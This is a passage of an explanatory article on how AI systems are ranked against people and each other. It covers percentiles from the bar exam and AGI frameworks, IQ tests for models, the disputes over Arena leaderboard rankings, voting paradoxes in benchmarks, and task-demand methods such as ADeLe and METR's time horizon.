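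GPT-4's score on the written half was less reliable. The graders were lawyers without training in bar exam grading, and they compared GPT-4's essays with sample answers from Maryland instead of using the official marking guidelines. A written score 9 points lower would have put GPT-4 at about the 24th percentile of first-time takers on that half.

The original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion, VnExpress reports. Martínez did not dispute that GPT-4 had passed, since it scored 28 points above the usual pass mark. First-time takers are a sensible group for comparing GPT-4 with law graduates, and people who passed are a better group for comparing it with lawyers. February takers suit neither purpose. Even the percentile in the bottom row may overstate how well GPT-4 compares, because candidates gain almost nothing from points above the pass mark and so have little reason to prepare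 for a higher score.

### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) uses percentiles in its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). It rates systems by performance and by generality. The performance levels start at 0, which means no AI. An Emerging system equals or slightly exceeds an unskilled person at a task. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system at least the 90th, and an Exceptional system (originally called Virtuoso) at least the 99th. A Superhuman system outperforms every human.

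Each level has a narrow and a general version. Morris and colleagues rated Deep Blue as Exceptional Narrow AI. To qualify for the general version, a system must reach the level's threshold on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues classed the leading language models of September 2023 as Emerging AGI because they were Competent at short essays and simple coding but Emerging at most other tasks.

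They proposed no benchmark and did not fix what "most" means, though they expected the required share of tasks to be very high and probably below 100 per cent. A system's rating can depend heavily on this share. Suppose a system is at the 95th percentile on six tasks out of ten and at the 40th on the other four. It is an Expert AGI if a bare majority of tasks is enough, but only an Emerging AGI, two levels lower, if nine out of ten are required.

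### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

In March 2026 the same laboratory published a plan for the missing tests. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide human cognition into ten faculties:

- **Perception:** extracting and processing information from the senses, with text as a separate channel for AI systems
- **Generation:** producing speech, text, movements or actions on a computer
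- **Attention:** focusing on particular parts of a scene, a thought or a task
- **Learning:** acquiring knowledge, skills or understanding through experience, study or instruction
- **Memory:** storing and retrieving information over time
- **Reasoning:** drawing valid conclusions by applying logical principles
- **Metacognition:** knowing about one's own thinking, monitoring it and controlling it
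- **Executive functions:** planning, inhibition and flexible switching between ways of thinking
- **Problem solving:** finding effective solutions to problems in a particular domain
- **Social cognition:** interpreting social information and responding to it appropriately

Problem solving and social cognition are composite faculties that draw on several of the others. The list describes what a system can accomplish but doesn't specify how.

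Learning capacity is thus one of ten entries. Burnell and colleagues divide it further into forming concepts, associating things that occur together, learning from rewards, from watching others and from practice, and learning languages, including programming languages. They expect learning and memory to be hard to test separately. They count it as a failure of learning when a system recalls old facts but cannot update them, and as a failure of memory when it learns something and later loses it. They note that many current systems learn only during training or from material in the prompt, and argue that an adaptable system should also retain what it learns over time.

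Their evaluation protocol begins with a broad set of tasks that test each faculty. The tasks should be held out from developers so that a system cannot have seen the answers in training. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in difficulty and format, because a system may do well or badly on a task just because of how the tester presents it.

Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks as the system, with the same instructions, worked examples, response format and tools. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least completed upper secondary school, the equivalent of an American high school diploma. This would exclude few people in the United States, where 9 per cent of adults aged 25 and over had no diploma in 2022, according to Census Bureau figures reprinted in *Have We Reached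 AGI?* (2024). Even if everyone without a diploma scored below a system at the sample's median, that system would be at only about the 55th percentile of all adults. The exclusion would matter more in countries where fewer people finish school.

For each faculty, the evaluator then calculates the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. The ten percentages form the system's cognitive profile. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the median on even one faculty would probably struggle in some real situations, and that one above the median on all ten would probably do well in many.

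Being above the median on all ten faculties is a stricter standard than it sounds. If scores are normally distributed and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, near the usual figure for human mental tests, only one person in eleven would meet it. A system that does has more even strengths than most of the people it is compared with.

A system at the 99th percentile on every faculty would match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues caution that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to contain the full range of human ability, so they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions. They mention a somewhat stronger test, equalling or beating the best person in the sample on every faculty, but object that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The maximum also depends on the sample size. If IQ is normally distributed, the highest IQ among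 100 people would average about 138, among 1,000 about 149 and among 10,000 about 158.

### Tests built since

Burnell and colleagues plotted profiles only for hypothetical systems. They judged existing benchmarks insufficient, partly because many are public and partly because few cover metacognition, attention, learning or social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, a post on Google's blog, Burnell and Kelly (2026) invited outsiders to fill these gaps, and another in executive functions, through a contest on Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions. The contest offered $200,000 in prizes, with two awards of $10,000 for each of the five faculties and $25,000 for each of the four best entries overall.

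Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), a press release from the employer of two winners, names GAUGE as one of those four entries. GAUGE tests metacognition on mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. It measures how accurately a model judges its own confidence, and whether the model changes its behaviour when that confidence is low, for example by declining to answer. A model that reports doubt but does not change its behaviour can fail the test. The researchers ran GAUGE on eight models from four families. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), an entrant's account, describes another test, built for the executive functions track.

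Entrants could try their tests on a set of leading models, which covers only the first stage of the protocol. Turning the results into percentiles also requires a human sample. In November 2026 Google launched another Kaggle benchmark, Humanity's First Exam, with 544 elementary text and image prompts. One of them asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* explains that the benchmark measures whether a model solves such tasks, and slight variations of them, every time. This criterion-referenced score complements a percentile, because an average over many tasks can be high even if the system sometimes fails at tasks people find trivial.

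### Choosing and testing the people

The percentiles in Levels of AGI depend heavily on who counts as a "skilled adult". Morris and colleagues explain the term mainly through the example of written English, where the sample should contain only adults who are literate and fluent. The term is harder to apply to drafting a contract, where the comparison group could be everyone who has ever drafted one or only practising lawyers. The bar exam figures show how much a percentile can change between such groups.

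Morris and colleagues do not apply the phrase consistently. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people can draw. Most people have no training in drawing, so this compares DALL-E 2 with adults in general, and beating most of them does not show that it reaches the 90th percentile even among them.

Using a single representative sample of people avoids having to decide who is skilled, but it sets a low standard for specialist work. If fewer than one adult in a hundred is a doctor, a system could reach the 99th percentile on a medical test without beating any doctor. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead compares systems with a "well-educated adult". The game benchmark ARC-AGI-3 uses the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

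A system's percentile also depends on the conditions under which people took the test. Suppose people average 50 points with a minute per question and 60 with no time limit, with a standard deviation of 10 in both cases. A system that scores 65 is at the 93rd percentile of the timed group and the 69th of the untimed one. Researchers cannot settle which group to use by giving the system a minute too, because its speed depends partly on its hardware. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring response speed alongside the faculties.

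They also want to test systems with their built-in tools, because people use them that way and developers often do not disclose what their systems contain. They concede that this resembles concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures its memory. They require at minimum that people get the same tools, which makes the comparison fairer but still would not make it a test of memory. The bar exam had a related difficulty, because candidates take it without books and GPT-4 had trained on a huge body of text.

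Pay and effort are harder to equalise. People paid a flat fee have little reason to struggle with the fortieth puzzle, and if they give up, the system's percentile rises even though the system hasn't improved. Repeated attempts can also inflate the percentile. An AI system's results on a complex task may vary widely between attempts, so comparing its best attempt with people's only attempt gives it an advantage. A percentile is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also report how they recruited and paid people, and how much time, which tools and how many attempts each side had.

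### IQ tests given to models

People also give IQ tests to language models and look up the results in tables of human scores. The tables are valid for a model only if the same score reflects the same ability in models and humans. Psychologists call this measurement invariance, and they check for it even when comparing groups of people.

There are good reasons to doubt that it holds for language models. A person with a large vocabulary has usually worked out many words from context, so vocabulary is evidence of reasoning ability. A language model has trained on far more text than anyone could read, so its vocabulary is much weaker evidence. Recalling a string of digits strains a person's memory, but a model can refer back to the digits in its prompt.

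An invented battery of four subtests shows how this affects the total. A model is 3 standard deviations above the human mean in vocabulary and in remembering digits, 2 below it in picture puzzles and 1 below it in spatial rotation. A woman is 0.75 above the mean on all four. Both sets of *z* scores add up to 3. If every pair of subtests correlates at 0.5 in people, the standard deviation of the sum is √10, or about 3.16, and both get an IQ of 100 + 15 × 3 / 3.16 = 114. That score is a fair guide to how the woman would do on a fifth subtest but a poor one for the model, because the model's result would depend on whether the new subtest resembled vocabulary or picture puzzles.

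The program that Sanghi and Dowe wrote in 2003, which averaged an IQ of 96, is an extreme case because it could only answer familiar types of IQ question. Modern models can do much more, so their scores are not meaningless in the same way. But many IQ puzzles and their solutions are on the web, and a model may have seen them. IQ norms also normally depend on age, and there is no good way to choose an age group for a model. Morris and colleagues accept that psychological tests could contribute to an AGI benchmark if researchers first check that the tests are suitable for computing systems.

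Very high IQ scores are based on data from very few people. A norming sample of 2,000 people would include, on average, fewer than three with an IQ above 145, so a score of 160 for a model is mostly an extrapolation of the normal curve.

### When systems outscore everyone

In some fields AI systems have reached the top of the human rankings, and a percentile cannot show how far ahead of the best human they are. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports on an exhibition match at the contest's 2026 world finals. An OpenAI system without internet access scored 8,300 points and solved all five problems, including two that no human solved. The best human finalist scored 4,300, so the system would also have ranked first with 4,400 points.

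The scale becomes uninformative even before that. OpenAI's entries at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils, went from the 49th percentile in 2024 to the 98th in 2025. The next system could gain only two more percentile points, however much it improved.

The OpenAI result at AtCoder is still strong evidence about skill at such contests, because the finalists were among the best competitive programmers in the world. But OpenAI sponsored the event, and the system used software that let it spend more computation on the problems during the contest. The points therefore compare individual people with a system that includes this software and the extra computation.

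### The case for and against a human yardstick

*A Definition of AGI* argues that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so their abilities are a natural guide to what a test of it should cover. Human results also show how hard the tasks are. A score of 70 per cent is weak on a test where most people get 95, but strong on one where specialists get 40. Many practical decisions also require a comparison with people. For example, a hospital considering a diagnostic system needs to know whether it does better than the doctors who make those diagnoses now.

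A fixed human sample also provides a stable comparison. Legg and Hutter object that the population of machines keeps changing, which is a serious problem for ranking a model among other models but less so for ranking it among people, whose abilities change slowly.

Even with better sampling, a list of human faculties may include some that machines do not need and omit others that only machines have. Burnell and colleagues accept both points, and give perception by laser ranging as an example of the second. They also say that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to performance in real work. Until they do, a low percentile in attention, for example, shows that a system differs from people but not what it will get wrong.

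These objections matter little to the hospital if the tasks resemble its own and the comparison group is its doctors. They matter much more when someone uses a percentile to describe a system's general intelligence. In either case, researchers should publish raw scores alongside percentiles, so that readers can work out a system's percentile in another group and tell two systems apart even when both have outscored every human in the sample.

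## Ranking AI systems against one another

A person's percentile on a test depends on who else took it, but testers can sample from the human population. AI systems have no similar population. Developers release models in families, withdraw them after a year or two and sell one model at several settings. Anyone can publish an altered copy of an open-weight model, which is one whose trained parameters are free to download. Someone who claims that a system is "better than 95 per cent of comparable systems" therefore has to choose which systems to compare it with, and can often find a group that gives the desired figure.

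### Ten rivals and many percentiles

Suppose an invented system scores 70 on a benchmark. It came out in 2026 and costs $4 per million tokens, the word fragments by which developers bill. Ten rivals have taken the same benchmark:

| Rival | Developer | Year | Price | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | North | 2026 | $20 | 90 |
| B | North | 2026 | $5 | 80 |
| C | East | 2026 | $15 | 85 |
| D | East | 2025 | $4 | 65 |
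| E | South | 2026 | $3 | 60 |
| F | South | 2025 | $3 | 55 |
| G | West | 2025 | $2 | 50 |
| H | West | 2024 | $2 | 40 |
| I | West | 2024 | $1 | 35 |
| J | North | 2024 | $1 | 30 |

The system's percentile depends on which of them count:

| Comparison class | Rivals beaten | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 7 of 10 | 70 |
| Models from 2026 | 1 of 4 | 25 |
| Models at $5 or less | 7 of 8 | 88 |
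| Each developer's best model | 2 of 4 | 50 |
| All ten without the 2024 models | 4 of 7 | 57 |
| All ten and ten near-copies of A | 7 of 20 | 35 |
| All ten and ten near-copies of G | 17 of 20 | 85 |
| All ten and fifty near-copies of G | 57 of 60 | 95 |

The system is the same in every row. Fifty near-copies is plausible, given how many public models Ilić and Gignac discarded to avoid duplicates.

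Each comparison class suits a different purpose. A ranking of all released models mostly favors new ones, because even a mediocre recent model beats most old ones. Limiting the class to models released in the same year removes much of that advantage, though a December model still benefits from eleven more months of progress than a January one. Comparing models of equal size is useful to people who must run a model on their own hardware, and comparing models with equal training compute shows which developer trained most efficiently. But companies often keep both figures secret for their leading models. Price matters most to buyers and is public, but a developer can change it overnight, and a model with a low price per token may use many more tokens per answer. Counting only one version per developer removes near-copies, but the resulting list ranks companies more than models.

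Developers compete in several of these classes at once. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats a developer as trying to come first on many overlapping lists, such as open-weight models or models below a certain cost. This would explain why OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025 that were clearly weaker than its flagship.

### Ratings from head-to-head comparisons

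A percentile also requires every system to take the same test. Chess players get around this by earning ratings from games against each other, and AI evaluators have borrowed the method. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, gives each competitor a positive strength *π*. The probability that A beats B is

*π*(A) / (*π*(A) + *π*(B))

If A has a strength of 16 and B has 9, A should win 16 games in 25, or 64 per cent. Ratings usually appear on the scale that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, where a rating *R* is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength, plus a constant. The formula then becomes

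probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*R*(A) − *R*(B)) / 400))

For a gap of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is 0.562, and 1 / 1.562 gives 64 per cent again. A gap of 200 points gives 76 per cent, 400 gives 91 per cent, and 10 gives only 51.4 per cent. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same logistic curve, but compares a system with a benchmark instead of a rival. In both, only the gaps between scores have meaning.

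Elo's original procedure updates ratings after every game. The loser transfers to the winner a fixed number of points (often 32) multiplied by the predicted probability that the winner would lose. The ratings therefore depend on the order of the games. If two players start with equal ratings and each wins once, the player who won the first game finishes 3 points behind the other. The Bradley–Terry method fits all the results at once and rates the two as equal. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, add that only the fit to all results converges to the players' true strengths as games accumulate, provided that true strengths exist. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a platform for comparing answers to scientific questions, handles ties by counting each win as two wins and each tie as one win for each side.

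Like the Epoch index, the fit can compare competitors that have never played each other. If A beats B 64 per cent of the time and B beats C just as often, the method puts A 200 points above C. That inference assumes that strength is a single quantity and that all the games test the same thing.

### Arena

The best-known ranking of this kind comes from Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and took its current name in January 2026. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, votes for the better answer and then learns the models' names. By February 2026 Arena had collected more than 5 million votes.

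An Arena rating measures how often visitors prefer a model's answers, not how often those answers are right. In April 2025 the leaderboard included a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had customised to please human voters. The organisers complained that Meta should have made this clearer (Willison, 2025). The ranking also differs from those of other tests. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) found that models with higher scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles did not necessarily rate higher on LMArena.

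The margins between the top models are small. When Hays and colleagues wrote in March 2026, the first-ranked model won 58 per cent of its contests with the twentieth, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 56 points. With so many models this close together, luck can move a model up or down several places.

### The dispute over private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed criticism of the site. It draws on data on 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The team found that some developers tested many unreleased variants anonymously and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta had 27 such variants on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 between January and March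 2025. The team found none from academic laboratories.

A measured rating depends partly on luck, so the highest of several ratings is too high on average. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies received 1,052 and 1,069 points, with four other models between them. Two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

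LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* attributes the difference between the identical copies to ordinary noise, since their confidence intervals overlapped. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who is allowed to hide the lower score benefits from the noise. Singh and colleagues estimated this benefit by simulation, and their paper gives about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena objected that these numbers depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ, and estimated the benefit at 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes come in.

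A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure if the variants are identical. After 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest rating among 50 identical copies would be about 14 points too high on average. The gain is larger if the variants differ, but the developer has also found one that voters prefer, which LMArena considers a benefit of testing. Even so, a developer who picks from 27 variants has an advantage over one who enters a single model, and the ranking does not show it.

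Singh and colleagues also objected that a few companies received most of the data. From the number of contests each company's models had taken part in, they estimated that Google had received 19.2 per cent of all the data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent. To test whether having this data helps, they trained three versions of one small model with different shares of Arena data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, the version without Arena data won 23.5 per cent of its comparisons with a Llama model, and the version with 70 per cent Arena data won 49.9 per cent. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5 to 65.9 per cent. The experiment suggests that developers can train for the site's prompts without making a model better in general. It doesn't show how far a model would climb on the real leaderboard because, as LMArena replied,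 a language model judged the ArenaHard answers, not human voters.

LMArena and the critics disagreed about the share of open models mostly because they defined "open" differently. LMArena said the critics had put the share at 8.8 per cent when it was 40.9 per cent. The critics' paper gave 8.9 per cent for fully open-source models alone and another 29.7 per cent for open-weight models, a total of 38.6 per cent.

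Finally, the organisers had stopped or nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to voters, but listed only 47 as retired. Retiring models can distort a Bradley–Terry ranking if the prompts change over time. Singh and colleagues simulated four models whose strengths differed between two kinds of task, one common early on and the other common later. Removing one model halfway through changed the final order of all four, because that model's results reflected only the earlier mix of tasks.

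### Arena in 2026

The organisers have since changed several of these practices. In September 2025 LMArena still showed voters higher-rated models more often. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, says that publicly available models typically have equal chances of being shown, and Arena promises in it to publish a list of retired models. Developers may still test several variants before release and can still publish results selectively, but readers get a warning because the score of a model that voters first saw anonymously is labelled "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive.

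Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records further corrections. Since July 2025 the organisers have given less weight to contests that appear often, which matters because models receive very unequal numbers of votes. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a study in which Bradley–Terry ratings were accurate only when each model had a similar number of comparisons. Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, worked better with uneven numbers. In May 2026 Arena began to correct for a bias in some votes towards the answer on the left.

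Since January 2026, Arena has published a rank spread beside each model's rank, showing the best and worst ranks the model could hold. Arena's *Ranking method* defines the best possible rank as one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals do not lie entirely below it. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* gives ratings for ten leading models, based on votes released in July 2025. OpenAI's o3 ranked fourth, but only one interval lay entirely above its own and only one entirely below, so its spread among the ten ran from second to ninth.

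Near-copies remain a problem even when every score is public. Hays and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a developer improves its chance of coming first by entering the same model twice, because each copy has another chance of getting a lucky score. They propose that developers rank their own entries in advance. If the votes contradict that order, the models concerned all receive the lowest of their scores. For example, if a developer enters two copies and the one it ranked lower scores 1,069 by luck while the other scores 1,052, both receive 1,052, so the extra copy gives no advantage. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) instead proposes giving less weight to clusters of similar prompts and answers.

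Very few votes can decide first place. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, searched 57,477 Arena votes for the most influential ones and found that reversing three of them, or deleting five, changed the leader. Random changes barely affected the overall order, so the result is a reason to be wary of deliberate manipulation and near-ties, but not to dismiss the whole ranking as arbitrary.

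### Benchmarks as voters

Rankings that combine several benchmarks have a difficulty that more data cannot cure. Suppose each benchmark votes by ranking three systems:

| Place | Mathematics | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Pairwise comparisons of AI systems can form a cycle. With three benchmarks, system A can beat B on two, B can beat C on two, and C can beat A on two. Whichever system the evaluator ranks first, another beats it on most of the benchmarks. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox for elections in 1785. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these results would give all three systems the same rating and hide the cycle.

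Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found cycles in real data by treating accuracy and measures of efficiency as voters. On MMLU's formal logic questions, GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, Qwen1.5 was the fastest, and GPT-3.5 gave the shortest output. By majority vote, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, which beat GPT-3.5, which beat GPT-4. They found such cycles in 51 of 57 subjects. But accuracy and speed often conflict, so cycles are probably rarer among benchmarks that all measure capability and mostly rank models similarly.

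Evaluators can avoid cycles by averaging each system's ranks across benchmarks, but then the order of two systems can depend on a third. Suppose A beats B on three of five benchmarks. A's average rank is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A leads. Then a third system, C, is added. It finishes last on the three benchmarks that A wins and between B and A on the other two. B's average is still 1.6, but A's is now 1.8. Adding C has put B ahead of A, even though C comes last overall with an average of 2.6 and the scores of A and B haven't changed. Averaging percentiles can cause the same reversal, because a percentile is also a kind of rank.

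Adding a model to a ranking can reverse the order of two models already in it. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on high school world history by their average rank for accuracy, speed and output length. Claude 3 Opus was third and GPT-3.5 fifth. After they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, GPT-3.5 was fourth and Claude 3 Opus fifth. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so of the two, only Claude 3 Opus dropped in the speed ranking. Similar reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

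The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can avoid all such problems. Applied to benchmarks, his theorem concerns rules that always produce a consistent order, whatever the individual rankings are. No such rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

- If every benchmark puts A above B, the combined ranking does too.
- No single benchmark always decides the result.
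- The order of A and B depends only on how the benchmarks rank those two.

The theorem applies to rules that use only ranks. Averaging raw scores avoids it, because adding another system does not change the averages of A and B, but the evaluator must then assume that a point on one benchmark is worth the same as a point on another.

Researchers have responded by comparing voting rules or by looking for cases where the conflict does not arise. In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) applied several voting rules to benchmarks that combine many tasks. Zhang and Hardt (2024) used Arrow's theorem to argue that benchmarks with more diverse tasks have less stable rankings. Gordienko and colleagues point out that majority voting works if the models can be lined up so that each measure ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side.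 This held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tested. An evaluator can check for this pattern before publishing a combined ranking.

### What a stated comparison class must specify

Readers can check a claim about "comparable systems" only if they know which systems the group includes and on what date. In April 2026, Arena's leaderboard included models generally available to the public, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, but it now admits only developers' own foundation models that are available worldwide. The date should also identify the version of the scoring rule. On 12 October 2026, Arena changed how it scores models' reliability with command-line tools, and many models moved on the leaderboard although nobody had altered them.

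The class also needs limits on resources, such as price and the computation allowed per answer. In autumn 2026 Arena added Claude Opus 5.5 to three leaderboards at different effort settings: medium for search, high for text and maximum for web development. Anyone comparing the model's ranks on these leaderboards is therefore also comparing effort settings. The harness, the software that controls a model's memory, tools and prompts, can also matter. Arena marks some OpenAI entries on its coding leaderboard as using the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

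Finally, the evaluator must say whether settings, updates and altered copies count separately or as one system. A complete claim might read: "On 1 October 2026 the system scored higher than 19 of the 20 models that cost at most $5 per million tokens, counting each developer's newest model once, at its highest effort setting and in the same harness." Writing "19 of 20" is more useful than writing "95 per cent", because readers can see that adding one higher-scoring model to the comparison would lower the figure to about 90 per cent.

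## Ability profiles built from task demands

If a high jumper nearly always clears 1.60 metres, clears 1.75 about half the time and almost never clears 1.90, then 1.75 metres is a good summary of her ability, however well other jumpers do. Evaluators can measure an AI system in the same way. They first rate each task by how much of an ability it demands, then find the level of demand at which the system succeeds half the time.

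Suppose an evaluator has 500 tasks, 100 at each of five levels of demand for logical reasoning, and an invented system gets these results:

| Demand level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved out of 100 | 98 | 90 | 68 | 32 | 10 |

The system's success rate falls as demand rises, following an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle. This is the logistic curve of item response theory, plotted for a single system rather than a single item. It crosses 50 per cent halfway between levels 3 and 4, so the system's ability is 3.5.

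The system solved 60 per cent of the tasks. If the evaluator adds 500 tasks at level 5, that rate falls to 35 per cent. Its ability is still 3.5, because its success rate at each level has not changed.

Repeating this for several abilities gives a profile. If a system's four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the profile shows that the system will probably fail because its second ability is too low.

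### ADeLe

That last example comes from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), which introduced ADeLe (annotated demand levels), the most detailed method of this kind. The paper appeared as a preprint in March 2025, and *Nature* published it in April 2026.

In the preprint, ADeLe has 18 demand scales. Eleven are for cognitive abilities, such as attention, verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds. Five are for knowledge of the natural, applied, formal and social sciences and of everyday facts. The other two, volume and atypicality, are for things that make a task harder without requiring more of those abilities. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need. For example, if a question contains ten easy additions and all ten must be right, a system that gets each one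 right 95 per cent of the time will pass only about 60 per cent of such questions. Atypicality is how unlikely the task is to have appeared online or in textbooks, where a system could have memorised it. A separate measure records how hard the answer is to guess.

Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5+, for very high demand. As a rule of thumb, each level should be ten times harder for people than the one before. Roughly one person in 10 should be able to solve a level 2 task, one in 100 a level 3 task and one in 1,000 a level 4 task.

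GPT-4o rated each question on every scale. It received a description of the scale's levels with three sample questions per level, reasoned step by step, and gave a whole-number rating. Zhou and colleagues used this method on 16,108 text questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings.

Most questions demand several things at once, so a failure on a hard chemistry question may be due to the arithmetic. To reduce this effect, the researchers used a question to measure one ability only if none of its other demands was at a higher level. They then fitted a curve to the success rates at each level. For knowledge of natural sciences, this left 3,785 questions. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 on that scale.

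The study profiled 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Larger models did better on the knowledge scales, though the largest model in a family did only slightly better than the second largest. Reasoning models did better on logic and mathematics, and at picking out relevant information and understanding other minds. The result for understanding other minds is tentative because only about 300 questions tested that ability.

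Some of the best models had abilities above 5. These values depend partly on assumptions, because the battery has few questions at level 5 and the researchers made every curve fall towards zero at an imaginary level 20.

The ratings can also show what a benchmark tests. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that the designers of 14 benchmarks said they were testing with the abilities the questions actually tested. The best overlap was 40 per cent, for the science benchmark SciBench, and nine benchmarks had no overlap. This is a strict standard, because a benchmark can fail it just because its questions cover too narrow a range of difficulty.

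### Predicting success on new tasks

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model. Each predictor estimated the probability that its model would answer a question correctly, using only the question's demand ratings and guessability. They compared these predictors with one that used the average meaning of the question's words, and with a small Llama model trained to predict success from the full text.

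The table shows how well each method distinguished successes from failures. The score is the probability that the method gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word meanings | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
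| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

Demand ratings have a small advantage on unseen tasks and a larger one on unseen benchmarks. The probabilities predicted from them were also more accurate. On unseen tasks, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates was 2 percentage points, compared with 8 for the trained Llama. Training the demand-based predictor took 4 seconds on a laptop processor, while training the Llama predictor took 300 hours on a graphics processor, although producing the ratings also took resources.

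Prediction was weaker for reasoning models. The prediction score for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unseen benchmarks, while the score for GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues think prediction gets worse on unseen tasks and benchmarks mainly because their own set of questions covers too few combinations of demands. The set also had too few questions hard enough to challenge the best models. The drop is a serious limitation because evaluators most need predictions for the strongest models.

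Microsoft's *ADeLe* says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88 per cent accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The preprint gives similar scores for those two models, 0.88 and 0.87, but they come from familiar tasks and are not percentages of correct predictions. GPT-4o answered 71 per cent of the questions correctly, so always predicting success for it would have been 71 per cent accurate.

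These results support the demand ratings more than the profiles, because the predictor learned from the ratings and did not use the 50 per cent points. Six of the scales predicted about as well as the full set. The 18 abilities may still help explain failures, but successful prediction does not show that they are all separate.

### The dispute over AI reasoning

Some studies report that language models reason well, while others report that their reasoning breaks down on harder problems. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), ADeLe resolves this debate by showing that the tests used demand very different levels of the same abilities. Microsoft reports that the same model can score above 90 per cent on an easy reasoning test and below 15 per cent on a demanding one.

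This explains much of the conflict between the scores. Reasoning is then a matter of degree, like how high a person can jump. But some sceptics accept that models get the right answers and still doubt that they do so by reasoning. Plotting success against difficulty does not settle that, because a system that had memorised many common patterns would also do worse as problems became harder and less familiar. The atypicality scale helps only if its ratings reflect what the model saw in training.

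### METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, rates tasks by a single demand, the time a skilled person needs to complete them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the human completion time of tasks that a system has a 50 per cent chance of completing.

The current version has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering. METR typically has about four engineers attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each AI system then attempts the task several times, and a program scores the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give METR's original formula:

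log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × log₂(*t*)

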